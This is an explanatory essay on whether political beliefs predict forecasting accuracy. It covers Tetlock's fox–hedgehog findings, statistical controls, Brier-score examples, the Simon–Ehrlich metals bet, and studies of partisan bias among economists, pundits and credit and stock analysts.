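If belief and accuracy were correlated only because both are related to thinking style, their correlation would be r(BS) × r(SA). The formula subtracts this product from the raw correlation and rescales the result.

For example, suppose that higher scores mean more conservative beliefs, a more foxlike style and more accurate forecasts. Suppose also that the correlation is -0.06 between belief and accuracy, 0.30 between style and accuracy, and -0.20 between belief and style. The expected correlation through style is -0.20 × 0.30 = -0.06, the same as the raw correlation between belief and accuracy. The top of the formula is therefore -0.06 + 0.06 = 0, so the controlled correlation is zero. Conservatives in this example forecast very slightly worse, but only because fewer of them are foxes.

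Controlling for style can also have other effects. The first row of this table is the example above, and all the rows are hypothetical.

| Belief and accuracy (raw) | Belief and style | Style and accuracy | Belief and accuracy (controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.06 | -0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.00 | -0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.12 | -0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

In the second row, the raw correlation is zero even though the belief has a small advantage, because the people who hold it tend to reason worse. The last two rows both have a raw correlation of 0.12, roughly the threshold for significance in Tetlock's study. Controlling for style halves that correlation if believers tend to be foxes and increases it by more than half if they tend to be hedgehogs. Controlling for style could therefore shrink or increase the boomster-doomster effect, depending on which camp has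 more foxes.

The raw correlation between pessimism and accuracy is useful to a newspaper editor who knows only that an expert is a doomster and wants to know whether to expect worse forecasts. A researcher who wants to know whether pessimism itself makes people less accurate gets closer to an answer by controlling for thinking style. But if beliefs affect style, for example because becoming attached to a grand theory turns people into hedgehogs, the controlled correlation leaves out part of the harm the theory does to their accuracy.

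Tetlock probably did not control for thinking style when he found no link between accuracy and left-right politics or realism. Overcoming Bias describes him as looking for factors that correlate with accuracy, and neither that post nor Collins mentions a comparison of left and right with style held constant. It is therefore safer to say that left and right were about equally accurate than that they were equally accurate once style is controlled. For extremity, however, Tetlock compared extremists with moderates separately among foxes and among hedgehogs. This roughly holds style constant and also shows the interaction between extremity and style, which a single partial correlation would average away.

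Controlling for thinking style also works only as well as the questionnaire that measures it. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to -0.02, but controlling for people's noisier ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. A careless analyst would conclude from the remaining correlation that something besides the weather connects ice cream sales with drowning.

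Noise in the style questionnaire is probably a small problem for the left-right comparison. In the example where conservatives do slightly worse because of their style, suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.65, like the open-mindedness scale in the Good Judgment Project. The correlation after controlling for style would then be about -0.02 instead of zero, a difference too small to detect in a study of this size. Noise is a bigger problem for extremity, which is much more strongly correlated with style.

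### What "no significant difference" can rule out

The correlation between left-right politics and forecasting accuracy in Tetlock's study fell short of the roughly 0.12 needed for significance with 284 people. But a study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 39% of the time, and one of 0.05 only about 13% of the time. The true correlation would have to be about 0.17 for an 80% chance of detection. Even an observed correlation of exactly zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about -0.12 and 0.12.

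Correlations this small are little help in choosing a forecaster. If two camps of equal size differed in accuracy by a correlation of 0.10, a random member of the better camp would beat a random member of the other about 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.30, it would be about 67%. So the study is good evidence that the left-right difference was not large, though it can't show that there was none.

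A significant result for style and a non-significant one for belief don't show that style matters far more. If the significance levels refer to simple correlations across all 284 experts, the correlation was below 0.12 for left-right politics, at least 0.12 for the boomster-doomster effect, and at least 0.15 for style. The actual values could therefore be 0.11, 0.12 and 0.15, which are practically the same. The better evidence for a big difference is the gap between the average scores of foxes and hedgehogs, which is large compared with the other gaps in the table. A proper test of Tetlock's claim would compare the correlations for style and belief directly.

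The choice of questions could also affect the results. In *Tackling Tetlock*, on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that Tetlock deliberately left out questions that experts would find too easy, so the study shows experts to be overconfident only on matters they disagree about. This is a good objection to the claim that experts are hardly better than chimps, but it matters less for the comparison of left and right. The two camps presumably give similar answers to questions on which experts agree, so any difference between them should show up on the controversial ones.

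Averaging over many topics can hide an effect of belief. If the left is better at forecasting some things and the right is better at others, their overall scores can be equal even though politics matters on nearly every question. Tetlock and colleagues found a large effect on a single topic when they studied views on nuclear deterrence. In 1997, 34 forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat in the next 10 and 25 years, and those who thought deterrence was robust were more accurate. The correlation between seeing deterrence as robust and forecasting error was -0.51, well past the 0.34 or so that a sample of 34 needs for significance. The same belief was not correlated with their estimates of how likely nuclear weapons were to spread to other countries. An average over both topics could make the belief look unimportant.

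Significance tests also can't show whether a camp was lucky, because all of Tetlock's experts lived through the same events. Forecasts of nuclear war are an extreme case. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave lower odds of war than the other forecasters, and because no war happened, they scored 0.01 against the others' 0.06 on the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73.

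## Why dogmatic experts erred in opposite directions

Left-wing and right-wing experts were about equally accurate in Tetlock's study, but hedgehogs with extreme views forecast poorly whichever side they were on. Optimistic hedgehogs expected too much improvement and pessimistic ones too much decline. These two errors reduced accuracy by about the same amount, so neither group was much more accurate than the other.

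### Expecting too much change

Forecasters in the study generally overestimated the probability of change. Steve LeCompte, who reviewed the book for the investment-research site CXO Advisory, reports that experts did this more than people forecasting outside their field, and hedgehogs more than foxes. On a typical three-outcome question, hedgehogs tended to shift probability from "no change" to whichever direction of change their theory favoured. They were also more likely to assign probabilities of 0% or 100%.

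Part of the problem seems to be how experts turned a theory into a probability. According to Collins, few of Tetlock's experts spontaneously allowed for the chance that their theory was wrong, and they almost always gave odds as if their own interpretation of the world were correct.

Suppose two economists forecast whether growth will rise after a government deregulates. A free-market theory puts the chance at 90%, and a rival theory puts it at 20%. The first economist is 70% sure of the free-market theory, so their forecast should be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. The second is 70% sure of the rival theory, so their forecast should be 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%. If both ignore their doubts, they will forecast 90% and 20%, each shifted toward their own theory, and will disagree by 70 points instead of 28.

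Begley's *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* lists hedgehogs' forecasts that the House of Saud would fall, that the European Monetary Union would collapse, and that ethnic conflict would break up Canada as it had Yugoslavia. Some left-wing hedgehogs thought that people who oppose dictators are virtuous, and failed to foresee how repressive Iran's 1979 revolution would be. They also thought that getting involved in a regional war always leads to a quagmire, and predicted that the first Gulf War would last 20 years and kill 50,000 Americans. The fighting ended within weeks, and fewer than 400 Americans died.

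The left was therefore too hopeful about Iran and too gloomy about the Gulf. Whether a political camp errs towards optimism or pessimism depends on what its theory implies about the people involved, which is one reason why an average over many questions can show no difference between left and right. Dogmatic experts tended to predict too much change, but not always. Conservatives who agreed with Jeane Kirkpatrick predicted too little, because they expected the Soviet Union to perpetuate itself. On the economy, some optimists forecast a Dow Jones index of 36,000 and some pessimists forecast a global depression.

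### How opposite errors produce equal scores

Suppose over many questions things get worse 25% of the time, stay the same 50% of the time and get better 25% of the time. A dogmatic optimist gives these outcomes probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70% on every question. The optimist's Brier score is 0.14 when things get better, 1.14 when they stay the same and 1.34 when they get worse. The average is 0.25 × 1.34 + 0.5 × 1.14 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.94.

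A dogmatic pessimist who gives the outcomes 70%, 20% and 10% also averages 0.94. For both forecasters, 0.57 of the 0.94 comes from questions where little changed. The table compares them with a fox, who gives the outcomes 25%, 50% and 25%, and with someone who gives all three equal odds. It also shows how each scores in a good decade and a bad one. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster (worse, same, better) | Steady period (25%, 50%, 25%) | Good decade (10%, 40%, 50%) | Bad decade (50%, 40%, 10%) |
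|---|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic optimist (10%, 20%, 70%) | 0.94 | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Dogmatic pessimist (70%, 20%, 10%) | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.66 |
| Fox (25%, 50%, 25%) | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Equal odds | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The optimist has the best score in the table for the good decade, but beats the fox by only 0.015, and loses to the fox by 0.465 in the bad decade. Over one decade of each kind, the fox does better, averaging 0.675 against 0.90 for both the optimist and the pessimist. Someone who checked the scores only at the end of the good decade would probably still conclude that optimists understand the world better. The optimist overtakes the fox only when the trend is strong. If things stay the same 40% of the time, they have to get better at least 49% of the time.

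The example favors the fox in the steady period, because this fox knows exactly how often each outcome occurs. In the other two periods the fox is at a disadvantage, because they never adjust their forecast. A fox who noticed the trend in the good decade and changed their forecast to 10%, 40% and 50% would score 0.58.

Averaging the forecasts themselves also cancels opposite errors. The optimist's and pessimist's forecasts average 40%, 20% and 40%, which scores 0.76 in the steady period. That is much better than 0.94 but still worse than equal odds, because both forecasters underrate the chance of no change and averaging can't fix a shared error.

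The errors of Tetlock's real hedgehogs cancelled out better than in this example. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of the individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of the individual foxes. The hedgehogs' errors probably cancelled out because they had many different big ideas, including some that implied little would change. If a third hedgehog joins the optimist and the pessimist and gives 10%, 80% and 10%, the average of the three forecasts scores 0.64, which is better than their individual scores of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.76.

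Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest that, as a rule of thumb, people who use forecasts consult four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, and average the six forecasts. The hedgehogs' forecasts also show the range of outcomes worth planning for. The rule depends on having both kinds of hedgehog, since optimistic hedgehogs alone would all be wrong in the same direction.

### Why the errors persisted

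Experts who learned from mistakes like these would gradually become more moderate. Tetlock tested whether they changed their minds as much as they should have once an outcome was known. His standard was Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. The revision it prescribes depends on how confident the expert was in their theory and how likely the event was under that theory and under its rival.

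Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory. The theory gives an event a 20% chance, the rival theory gives it a 60% chance, and the event happens. The expert's confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%, which is a drop of 23 points. Collins and LeCompte both report that hedgehogs moved only 19% of the prescribed amount after a surprise, while foxes moved 59%. In this example, a hedgehog would drop to 76% and a fox to 67%. The gap widens if the same kind of surprise happens again:

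| Confidence in the theory | At the start | After one surprise | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 80% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| Fox | 80% | 67% | 51% | 36% |
| Hedgehog | 80% | 76% | 71% | 66% |

After three surprises, the hedgehog still thinks the theory is probably right. The fox has given up on it, though more slowly than the evidence warrants.

When their forecasts were right, hedgehogs moved 80% of the prescribed amount and foxes 60%. So foxes were about equally slow to learn from success and from failure, but hedgehogs learned about four times as much from success as from failure. If the expert in the example has one failure followed by one equally informative success, the two should cancel out and leave their confidence at 80%. A fox would end at 78% and a hedgehog at 87%. Hedgehogs can therefore become surer of a theory whose forecasts are wrong half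 the time. In some of Tetlock's exercises, they became more confident immediately after being wrong.

LeCompte describes two other habits that protected experts' theories. Experts readily accepted supporting evidence and scrutinised contrary evidence. Foxes admitted this reluctantly, but hedgehogs defended it, arguing that a challenge to established knowledge deserves special scrutiny. That is reasonable up to a point, since a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake. But hedgehogs also responded less than foxes to the quality of contrary evidence, which suggests that hedgehogs weren't simply applying a high standard.

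The second habit was misremembering past forecasts. Experts recalled their own as more accurate than they had been and their rivals' as less accurate, which gave them less reason to change their minds. Hedgehogs did this more than foxes.

### Seven excuses

When experts did recognise that a forecast had failed, they usually had an explanation. LeCompte lists seven kinds that Tetlock recorded, and hedgehogs relied on them more. Someone who forecast that Quebec would leave Canada could say that the test was unfair because the conditions they had assumed never came about, or that an unlikely outside shock got in the way. They could say that it nearly happened, since the separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point, or that it will still happen. They could also say that politics is hopelessly unpredictable, that they had bad luck, or that it is better to warn of a break-up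 that doesn't come than to miss one that does.

Any of these excuses can be true. The Dow Jones index did reach 36,000 in 2021, about two decades after its best-known boosters wrote a book predicting it would happen soon. The excuses looked suspicious because experts used them selectively. Collins notes that many experts wanted credit for predictions that nearly came true, but almost none asked Tetlock to give a rival the same credit. Collins also says that forecasters who at first thought they were good at forecasting sounded like radical sceptics about it by the end.

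Tetlock says in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs usually belong to political or theoretical movements whose members help them explain away unexpected evidence. His example is an expert who wrongly said that a country had weapons of mass destruction, but insists that it was better to overestimate the danger than to underestimate it. This sounds like the argument that many supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq made afterwards. A fox, who holds several theories tentatively, is less likely to have a movement to help with excuses.

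### Could better scoring rescue the hedgehogs?

None of Tetlock's adjustments to the scores closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes, and LeCompte's review explains why.

One of Tetlock's adjustments accounted for forecasters' values by counting false alarms less for those who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a disaster. This helps pessimistic hedgehogs, but optimistic hedgehogs made the opposite mistake and would need the opposite adjustment. LeCompte says that extreme optimists and extreme pessimists both lowered the hedgehogs' average, and that no logical correction removed the deficit.

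Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helped foxes as well as hedgehogs, so the gap between them remained. Hedgehogs were wrong so often when they were boldest that no reasonable bonus for correct bold predictions made up for it, though some hedgehogs thought they deserved one. Allowing for disputes about what had happened didn't close the gap either, because hedgehogs and foxes raised them about equally often.

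Giving forecasters credit for near misses helped hedgehogs catch up, because they had more misses to excuse. But closing the gap completely took implausibly large amounts of credit. The adjustment is also one-sided unless forecasters lose some credit for correctly predicting events that almost didn't happen.

Another defence of hedgehogs is that they care more about influencing events or getting attention than about accuracy. Tetlock found that this motive was unrelated both to being a hedgehog and to accuracy. Tschoegl and Armstrong argue more convincingly that sincere hedgehogs can be useful even when they are wrong. Clients ignore forecasters who don't believe their own forecasts. In experiments, Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that sincere dissenters were better than devil's advocates at making people think about opposing arguments.

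### Conditional forecasts

In the Cato Unbound exchange, Cochrane defends hedgehogs as good at conditional forecasts, and his argument depends on the difference between correlation and cause. He points out that the slope of the yield curve, which compares long-term and short-term interest rates, helps predict recessions, but a government couldn't necessarily prevent a recession by changing the slope. To predict what a policy will do, an economist has to understand causes, and Cochrane thinks a few simple principles are better for this than a mixture of perspectives.

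His best example is Milton Friedman. In 1968, Friedman correctly predicted that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down and would instead lead to stagflation, a combination of high inflation and high unemployment. Friedman reasoned from a single theory and ignored the big computer models of the time.

Friedman's success is weak evidence about hedgehogs in general, because we remember it for being a success. An outsider in 1968 would have had to pick him out from other economists who were just as sure of incompatible theories. Cochrane also says that good hedgehogs know the limits of their knowledge, and that Friedman didn't produce quarterly inflation forecasts. Friedman was therefore less like the hedgehogs in Tetlock's study, who were confident about the details too.

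The economist Robin Hanson replied that researchers can test conditional forecasts by scoring only those whose conditions come true. If a quarter of the conditions come true, researchers need four times as many forecasts to get the same number of scores. Hanson asked whether Cochrane would volunteer for such a study.

Researchers would also need forecasters to agree in advance on what counts as the policy. Gardner and Tetlock warn that someone could otherwise blame a failure on the details. Until somebody runs such a study, Cochrane's defence is possible but unproven.

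The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argued for combining the two styles. He asks many experts for facts about a dispute, such as what each party wants, how much it cares and how much influence it has. He then uses one game-theory model to make a prediction from their answers. He says that in May 2010 he used a related theory to warn an investment group that Hosni Mubarak's regime in Egypt faced replacement within the year. Mubarak fell in February 2011.

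Gardner and Tetlock thought the idea plausible but wanted to see whether the model could beat a simple average of the same experts' forecasts. They note that averages often beat 80% or more of the individuals in a group. A model that beats most of its experts may therefore be no more accurate than their average.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The best-known contest between a boomster and a doomster lasted a decade. The doomster was Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist and author of *The Population Bomb* (1968), who expected a growing population to run short of resources. He once said he would take an even-money bet that England would not exist in 2000. The boomster was Julian Simon, a University of Maryland economist, who thought that when a material becomes scarce and expensive, people use less of it, find new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle, and that its price ends up lower than before.

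In 1980, Simon invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year, and to bet that their prices would rise. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year period. They put $200 on each metal, and the loser would pay the change in the inflation-adjusted price. By 1990, all five inflation-adjusted prices had fallen, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

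Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) describes this sum as the fall in the value of a $1,000 basket, which would be 58%. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?*, by Pooley and Tupy, puts the real fall at 36%. The 36% figure fits the price changes of the individual metals better, since tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% but the other three fell by about a quarter or less.

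People who oppose environmental regulation have often used Simon's win as proof that scarcity isn't a serious problem. To check whether he was lucky, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, calculated who would have won the same bet in each of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. The decade he and Simon bet on was one of the 15 worst for him. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59.5% of the time.

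Other analysts got different answers by changing the measure:

| Analysis | How it measures prices | Bets Simon would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, 1900–2008 | adjusted for inflation | 38.4% |
| Our World in Data, decade by decade, each metal separately | adjusted for inflation | about half |
| HumanProgress, 1900–2019 | hours of blue-collar work needed to buy the metals | 54.2% |
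| HumanProgress, without war years | hours of blue-collar work needed to buy the metals | 69.9% |

The 61.6% figure is weaker evidence than the count of 99 bets suggests, because each ten-year period shares nine years with the next and only ten separate decades fit into the data. HumanProgress also measures something slightly different, because metals become more affordable whenever wages grow faster than metal prices, even if the metals are no less scarce. Leaving out the war years favors Simon more than the original terms did. The bet's war clause would have cancelled it if the United States had been at war on one date in September 1990, whereas Pooley and Tupy drop about a third of the years since 1910.

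The choice of period matters as much as the choice of measure. According to Kiel and colleagues, an earlier analysis found that Simon would have won a rematch from 1990 to 2000, so an observer in 2000 could have counted two wins in a row for the boomsters. But Ehrlich's best period in the data set was 1998 to 2008. Chance affected even the original bet. Our World in Data points out that if the bet had ended a year earlier, nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than in 1980. *Better lucky than good*, a 2022 paper by Emmett and Grabowski, treats the bet as Simon's short sale of a portfolio picked by Ehrlich, to study how the choice of metals, amounts and dates affected the result.

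The ten-year bet was a poor test of either man's theory, because both theories were about the long run. Inflation-adjusted prices of the five metals are now similar to those in 1900, although the world produces about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. Hannah Ritchie, who wrote the Our World in Data analysis, concludes that this fits Simon's view better than Ehrlich's. Simon expected prices to fall and Ehrlich expected a steep rise, so level prices don't fully bear out either man. But they do match the claim Simon had offered to bet on, that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run.

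A fair assessment of Ehrlich would use all his forecasts. He predicted large-scale famines, but the food supply per person has increased since the 1980s. After his death, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) criticised a leading scientific journal's eulogy, which called him a visionary. The title goes too far if it includes metal prices, because he would have won many similar bets on them. A fair assessment of doomsters in general would include many other people.

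The bet also didn't require either man to say how confident he was. By Kiel and colleagues' count, a doomster certain of rising prices at the start of each of the 99 periods would have averaged a Brier score of 0.77, and a boomster equally certain of falling prices would have averaged 1.23. Someone who said 50% every time would have beaten both with a score of 0.50.

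## Cases where political sympathy did predict forecasting error

Tetlock found no significant difference in accuracy between left and right, but his experts answered questions about many countries and subjects, under many governments. Averaging over such a broad range could easily hide an effect of belief that appears only in some circumstances. Later researchers studied narrower groups of Americans and found that political sympathy predicted forecasting error among economists, pundits and credit analysts.

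### Economists and the president's party

The Wall Street Journal has surveyed professional economists about growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates since the 1980s. Most such surveys are anonymous, but the Journal publishes each forecaster's name. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) used the names to find out which party the forecasters supported and compared the forecasts of the two parties' supporters.

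The researchers used three kinds of records to identify the economists' politics. Election authorities publish the names of people who give a candidate for federal office $200 or more in a year, and the researchers assigned a donor to a party if more than 80% of the donations went to it. Voter registration files list many people's party. Work histories show who has held a political job, such as Richard Berner, whom President Obama appointed to run the Office of Financial Research. Lakdawala wrote in an article first published by The Conversation that they identified the politics of 122 of the more than 300 economists in the survey.

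The method has two weaknesses. Fewer than 1% of Americans donate enough to appear in the records, so donors are probably more partisan than the average economist. The voter files show only the latest registration, which may be wrong for someone who has changed parties. But using either source alone gives almost the same result, so neither problem seems serious.

The most detailed figures come from slides that Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) presented under the same title. They cover 111 economists (55 Democrats and 56 Republicans) from January 1986 to April 2023. The table shows errors in forecasts of GDP growth two quarters ahead, measured as the absolute difference between forecast and actual growth in percentage points.

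| | Democratic economists | Republican economists |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth forecast under Democratic presidents | 2.60% | 2.64% |
| Average growth forecast under Republican presidents | 2.68% | 3.11% |
| Average error under Democratic presidents | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Average error under Republican presidents | 2.80 | 3.16 |

Democratic and Republican economists made almost identical growth forecasts under Democratic presidents, but Republicans forecast about 0.4 percentage points more growth under Republican presidents. The gap was 0.45 points when the researchers compared each economist with their own usual forecasts and with everyone else's forecasts in the same month. It stayed between 0.37 and 0.50 points when they left out any one president, so it isn't only a reaction to Donald Trump. Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* puts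 the gap in the 2025 version of the study at 0.3 to 0.4 points, or 10–15% of average growth.

There was no such gap for inflation, unemployment or interest rates. The estimates ranged from -0.01 to -0.10 points, and all were small enough to be due to chance.

### Which party moved?

Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) first described this result differently. In a February draft covering 62 economists from 2003 to 2020, they concluded that economists are more optimistic about growth when their own party is in power. Their main estimate was that Democrats' growth forecasts, relative to Republicans', were 0.4 points higher under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. In the 2025 version, they instead find that Republicans forecast 0.3 to 0.4 points more growth under Republican presidents.

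Both descriptions fit the same data because the statistic is the difference between two gaps. In the draft, Democrats and Republicans both averaged 2.64% under Obama, so the gap was 0. Under George W. Bush and Trump, Democrats averaged 2.49% and Republicans 2.90%, a gap of 0.41 percentage points. The difference between the gaps is 0.41 whichever party is named first. The 2025 description is better because a reader of the draft's abstract could easily think that Democrats had been too hopeful about Obama, although the draft's table shows no gap in those years.

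It is harder to say whether Republicans became too hopeful under Republican presidents or Democrats became too gloomy. The draft describes Democratic forecasts as moving well below Republican ones in the Trump years, but the same gap could be described as Republican forecasts moving above Democratic ones. In the longer data, the Democrats' average was nearly the same under presidents of either party, while the Republicans' average was 0.47 points higher under Republican presidents. This suggests that Republican forecasts shifted, although the economy also differed between presidencies.

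Simple party loyalty would make each side optimistic about the economy under its own presidents and pessimistic under the other's. American households roughly fit this pattern. According to *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026), which uses surveys spanning 12 presidential elections since 1980, partisans' expectations for the national economy reverse sharply when the White House changes parties, but their expectations for their own finances and jobs do not. Republican economists, by contrast, were no more pessimistic than Democratic economists under Clinton, Obama or Biden.

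### Why only growth?

Kay and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each economist combines a prior belief with current data. The less reliable the data are, the more weight the prior belief gets:

forecast = w × prior belief + (1 − w) × what the data suggest

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the data are noisier. Suppose a tax cut is coming. A Republican's theory implies 4% growth, a Democrat's implies 3%, and the latest data suggest 2.5%. If w is 0.4, the Republican forecasts 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3.1%, and the Democrat forecasts 2.7%. If the data were reliable enough for w to be 0.05, their forecasts would differ by only 0.05 points. Growth is much harder to forecast than next year's unemployment or interest rates, so economists' theories have more influence on their growth forecasts.

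The model also implies that a gap should appear for other variables when they become harder to predict. This seems to have happened with inflation, which was stable at around 2% for most of the period. When it rose under Biden, Republican economists forecast higher inflation than Democratic ones did. Since most economists underestimated inflation in 2021, the Republicans' politics probably made them more accurate for a while. This episode barely affects the average for the whole period.

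The researchers think the main disagreement is about tax cuts. Lakdawala says they used Google Trends, which tracks what people search for, to measure when tax cuts were in the news, and found that Republican economists became more optimistic at those times. This fits the idea that Republican economists sincerely think tax cuts do more for growth, and that Republican presidents are more likely to cut taxes. It is hard to explain as mere loyalty to a president. The belief about tax cuts also explains why the gap is one-sided, since an economist who holds it has no particular reason to be pessimistic under a Democrat who leaves taxes alone.

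### What the optimism cost

Kay and colleagues conclude that Republican economists were less accurate under Republican presidents, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that their forecasts were higher. A simple comparison of the errors in the table shows an increase of 0.27 points under Republican presidents, with a margin of error so wide that it could easily be chance. Comparing each economist with themselves and with others in the same month gives a statistically significant increase of 0.165 points. Since errors under Republican presidents averaged about 3 points, the optimism made them only about 5% larger.

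Optimism makes forecasts less accurate when growth is weak and more accurate when growth is strong. If the Republicans' optimism had always hurt their accuracy, it would have added about 0.45 points to their errors, the full gap in forecasts. It added only a little over a third of that, so it must have helped in some quarters.

Forecasters from both parties made errors about twice as large under Republican presidents, probably because the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic happened then. Anyone who was more optimistic than average just before those shocks would have had a larger error, whatever their reason. An error caused by the pandemic, for example, is weak evidence against a theory of tax cuts. The finding that Republicans forecast more growth under their own presidents is solid, but it isn't clear how much of the loss in accuracy shows that their theory is wrong.

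### Pundits and the 2008 election

Politics seemed to matter much more among the pundits in *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (2011), by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues. Five final-year students at Hamilton College and their public policy professor, P. Gary Wyckoff, did the study, according to the college's *pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*. They picked 26 newspaper columnists, politicians and television commentators at random from a list of prominent ones, and looked for testable predictions in their columns and Sunday talk show appearances from September 2007 to December 2008. The individual tallies add up to 436 predictions.

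A correct prediction earned one point, a wrong one lost a point, and a hedged one earned nothing. The researchers divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten, giving a scale from -10 to 10. The economist Paul Krugman was right 15 times, wrong once and hedged once. His score of 14 ÷ 17 × 10 = 8.2 was the highest. The conservative columnist Cal Thomas was right once and wrong 14 times, and came last with -8.7. Faculty and students at the college rated each pundit's politics from 1 (most conservative) to 9 (most liberal).

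Liberal pundits predicted more accurately than conservative ones. Of the 30 variables the researchers tested on individual predictions, politics had the largest standardised effect on accuracy. They scored each prediction's error from 0 to 4, and the model's estimate was nearly 2 points worse for the most conservative pundit than for the most liberal one.

Liberals may have done better because Democrats won the 2008 election. About two-thirds of the predictions were about elections, and politicians and their allies usually predict that their own side will win. Senator Lindsey Graham, a close friend of the Republican candidate John McCain, was wrong in 27 of 41 predictions, partly because he kept saying in different ways that McCain would win. These were hardly 27 separate tests of his judgment. Liberals still did better when predictions about the November election were excluded. But the remaining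 predictions came from the same 16 months, and other events in that period could also have favored liberals. Krugman, for instance, often wrote about a coming economic crisis, which then happened.

The effective sample is only 26 people, and two of them strongly affect the result. The 15 pundits on the liberal side of the scale scored 3.7 on average, and the 11 on the conservative side scored 1.2. Without Thomas, the conservative average rises to 2.2, and without Thomas and Graham it rises to 2.8. Even with both included, chance alone would produce a gap of this size between two such groups about one time in eight. The researchers got a much stronger significance level by treating every prediction as a separate piece of evidence.

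The study's best-known conclusion, that most pundits predicted no better than a coin toss, is also questionable because its test counted hedged predictions as failures. The columnist George Will made 18 correct predictions, 14 wrong ones and 16 hedged ones, and the test classified him as significantly worse than a coin toss.

Donaldson and colleagues cautioned that conservatism might have explained events between 2000 and 2007 well, and they recommended repeating the exercise over several elections. A Republican victory, such as the 2004 election, would have been the natural comparison.

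### Analysts who judge companies

A credit rating is a kind of forecast of how likely a company is to repay its debts. In *Partisan Professionals*, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2021) used voter records to identify the party of analysts who rate American companies. Analysts who did not belong to the president's party lowered ratings more often. They compared analysts of different parties who covered the same firms at the same time, so the difference can't be due to one party's analysts rating weaker companies.

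Credit analysts are paid to be impartial, and their ratings affect what companies pay to borrow. The difference between Democratic and Republican analysts' downgrades is good evidence that political sympathy affects professional judgment, but weaker evidence that it causes errors. If a Democrat downgrades a firm under a Republican president and a Republican leaves its rating alone, either may have judged the firm better. To learn which, researchers have to check how often the firms later defaulted.

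*Forecasting in a Polarized World* compares the earnings forecasts of stock analysts who share a chief executive's politics with those of analysts who do not. Forecasts from analysts who did not share the executive's politics were 9–10% lower and 12–15% less accurate. The proposed explanation is that chief executives whose party is out of power talk more gloomily about the national economy. Analysts who support the party in power discount this gloom, so they blame more of the firm's troubles on the firm itself and forecast lower earnings. This can happen even if they don't know how the executive votes.

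The same analyst could therefore be accurate about one company and less accurate about another, depending on who runs each. If Democratic and Republican analysts cover similar mixes of companies, comparing the two groups could show no difference in accuracy.

### How these results fit with Tetlock's

All these effects depend on circumstances. The gap between economists appeared under presidents of one party and for one variable, and the liberal pundits' lead was measured in one election season. Tetlock averaged over a wide range of questions, which makes such effects hard to see in his results.

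Suppose that conservatives' Brier scores are 0.05 worse on questions about American growth under Republican presidents, and the same as liberals' on everything else. If a fifth of the questions are about growth, and Republicans are in office half the time, the overall difference is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005. A difference that small would not have been detectable in Tetlock's study of 284 people. The difference would be smaller still if some questions were about countries where the forecaster has no favourite party. An effect that changes direction, like the one among households, can average out to zero even if it is large at any given moment.

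Among the Journal's economists, the effect was smaller but still present when averaged over all presidents. When Kay and colleagues averaged each party's forecasts before scoring them, the Democrats' error was 0.20 points smaller than the Republicans' under Republican presidents, but only 0.06 points smaller under Democratic ones. Over the whole period, the Democrats' error was 2.17 points and the Republicans' 2.30, a statistically significant difference of about 6%. Kay and colleagues could detect such a small difference partly because they had more than 6,000 forecasts of the same variable, while Tetlock's experts answered many different questions.

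So Tetlock's result is best read to mean that neither left nor right is generally better at forecasting. A forecaster's politics can still be worth knowing. A reader of a Republican economist's growth forecast has some reason to adjust it downwards under a Republican president, but not under a Democratic one.

Averaging many forecasts would help less than it did with Tetlock's hedgehogs, whose errors went in different directions. If Republican economists are too optimistic and Democratic ones are about right, no opposite error cancels the optimism, and the average of a group with equal numbers of each keeps half of it, or about 0.2 points. Lakdawala therefore thinks the finding challenges the common assumption that combining diverse experts removes their biases. He suggests giving more weight to forecasters who have been accurate under the same kind of government.

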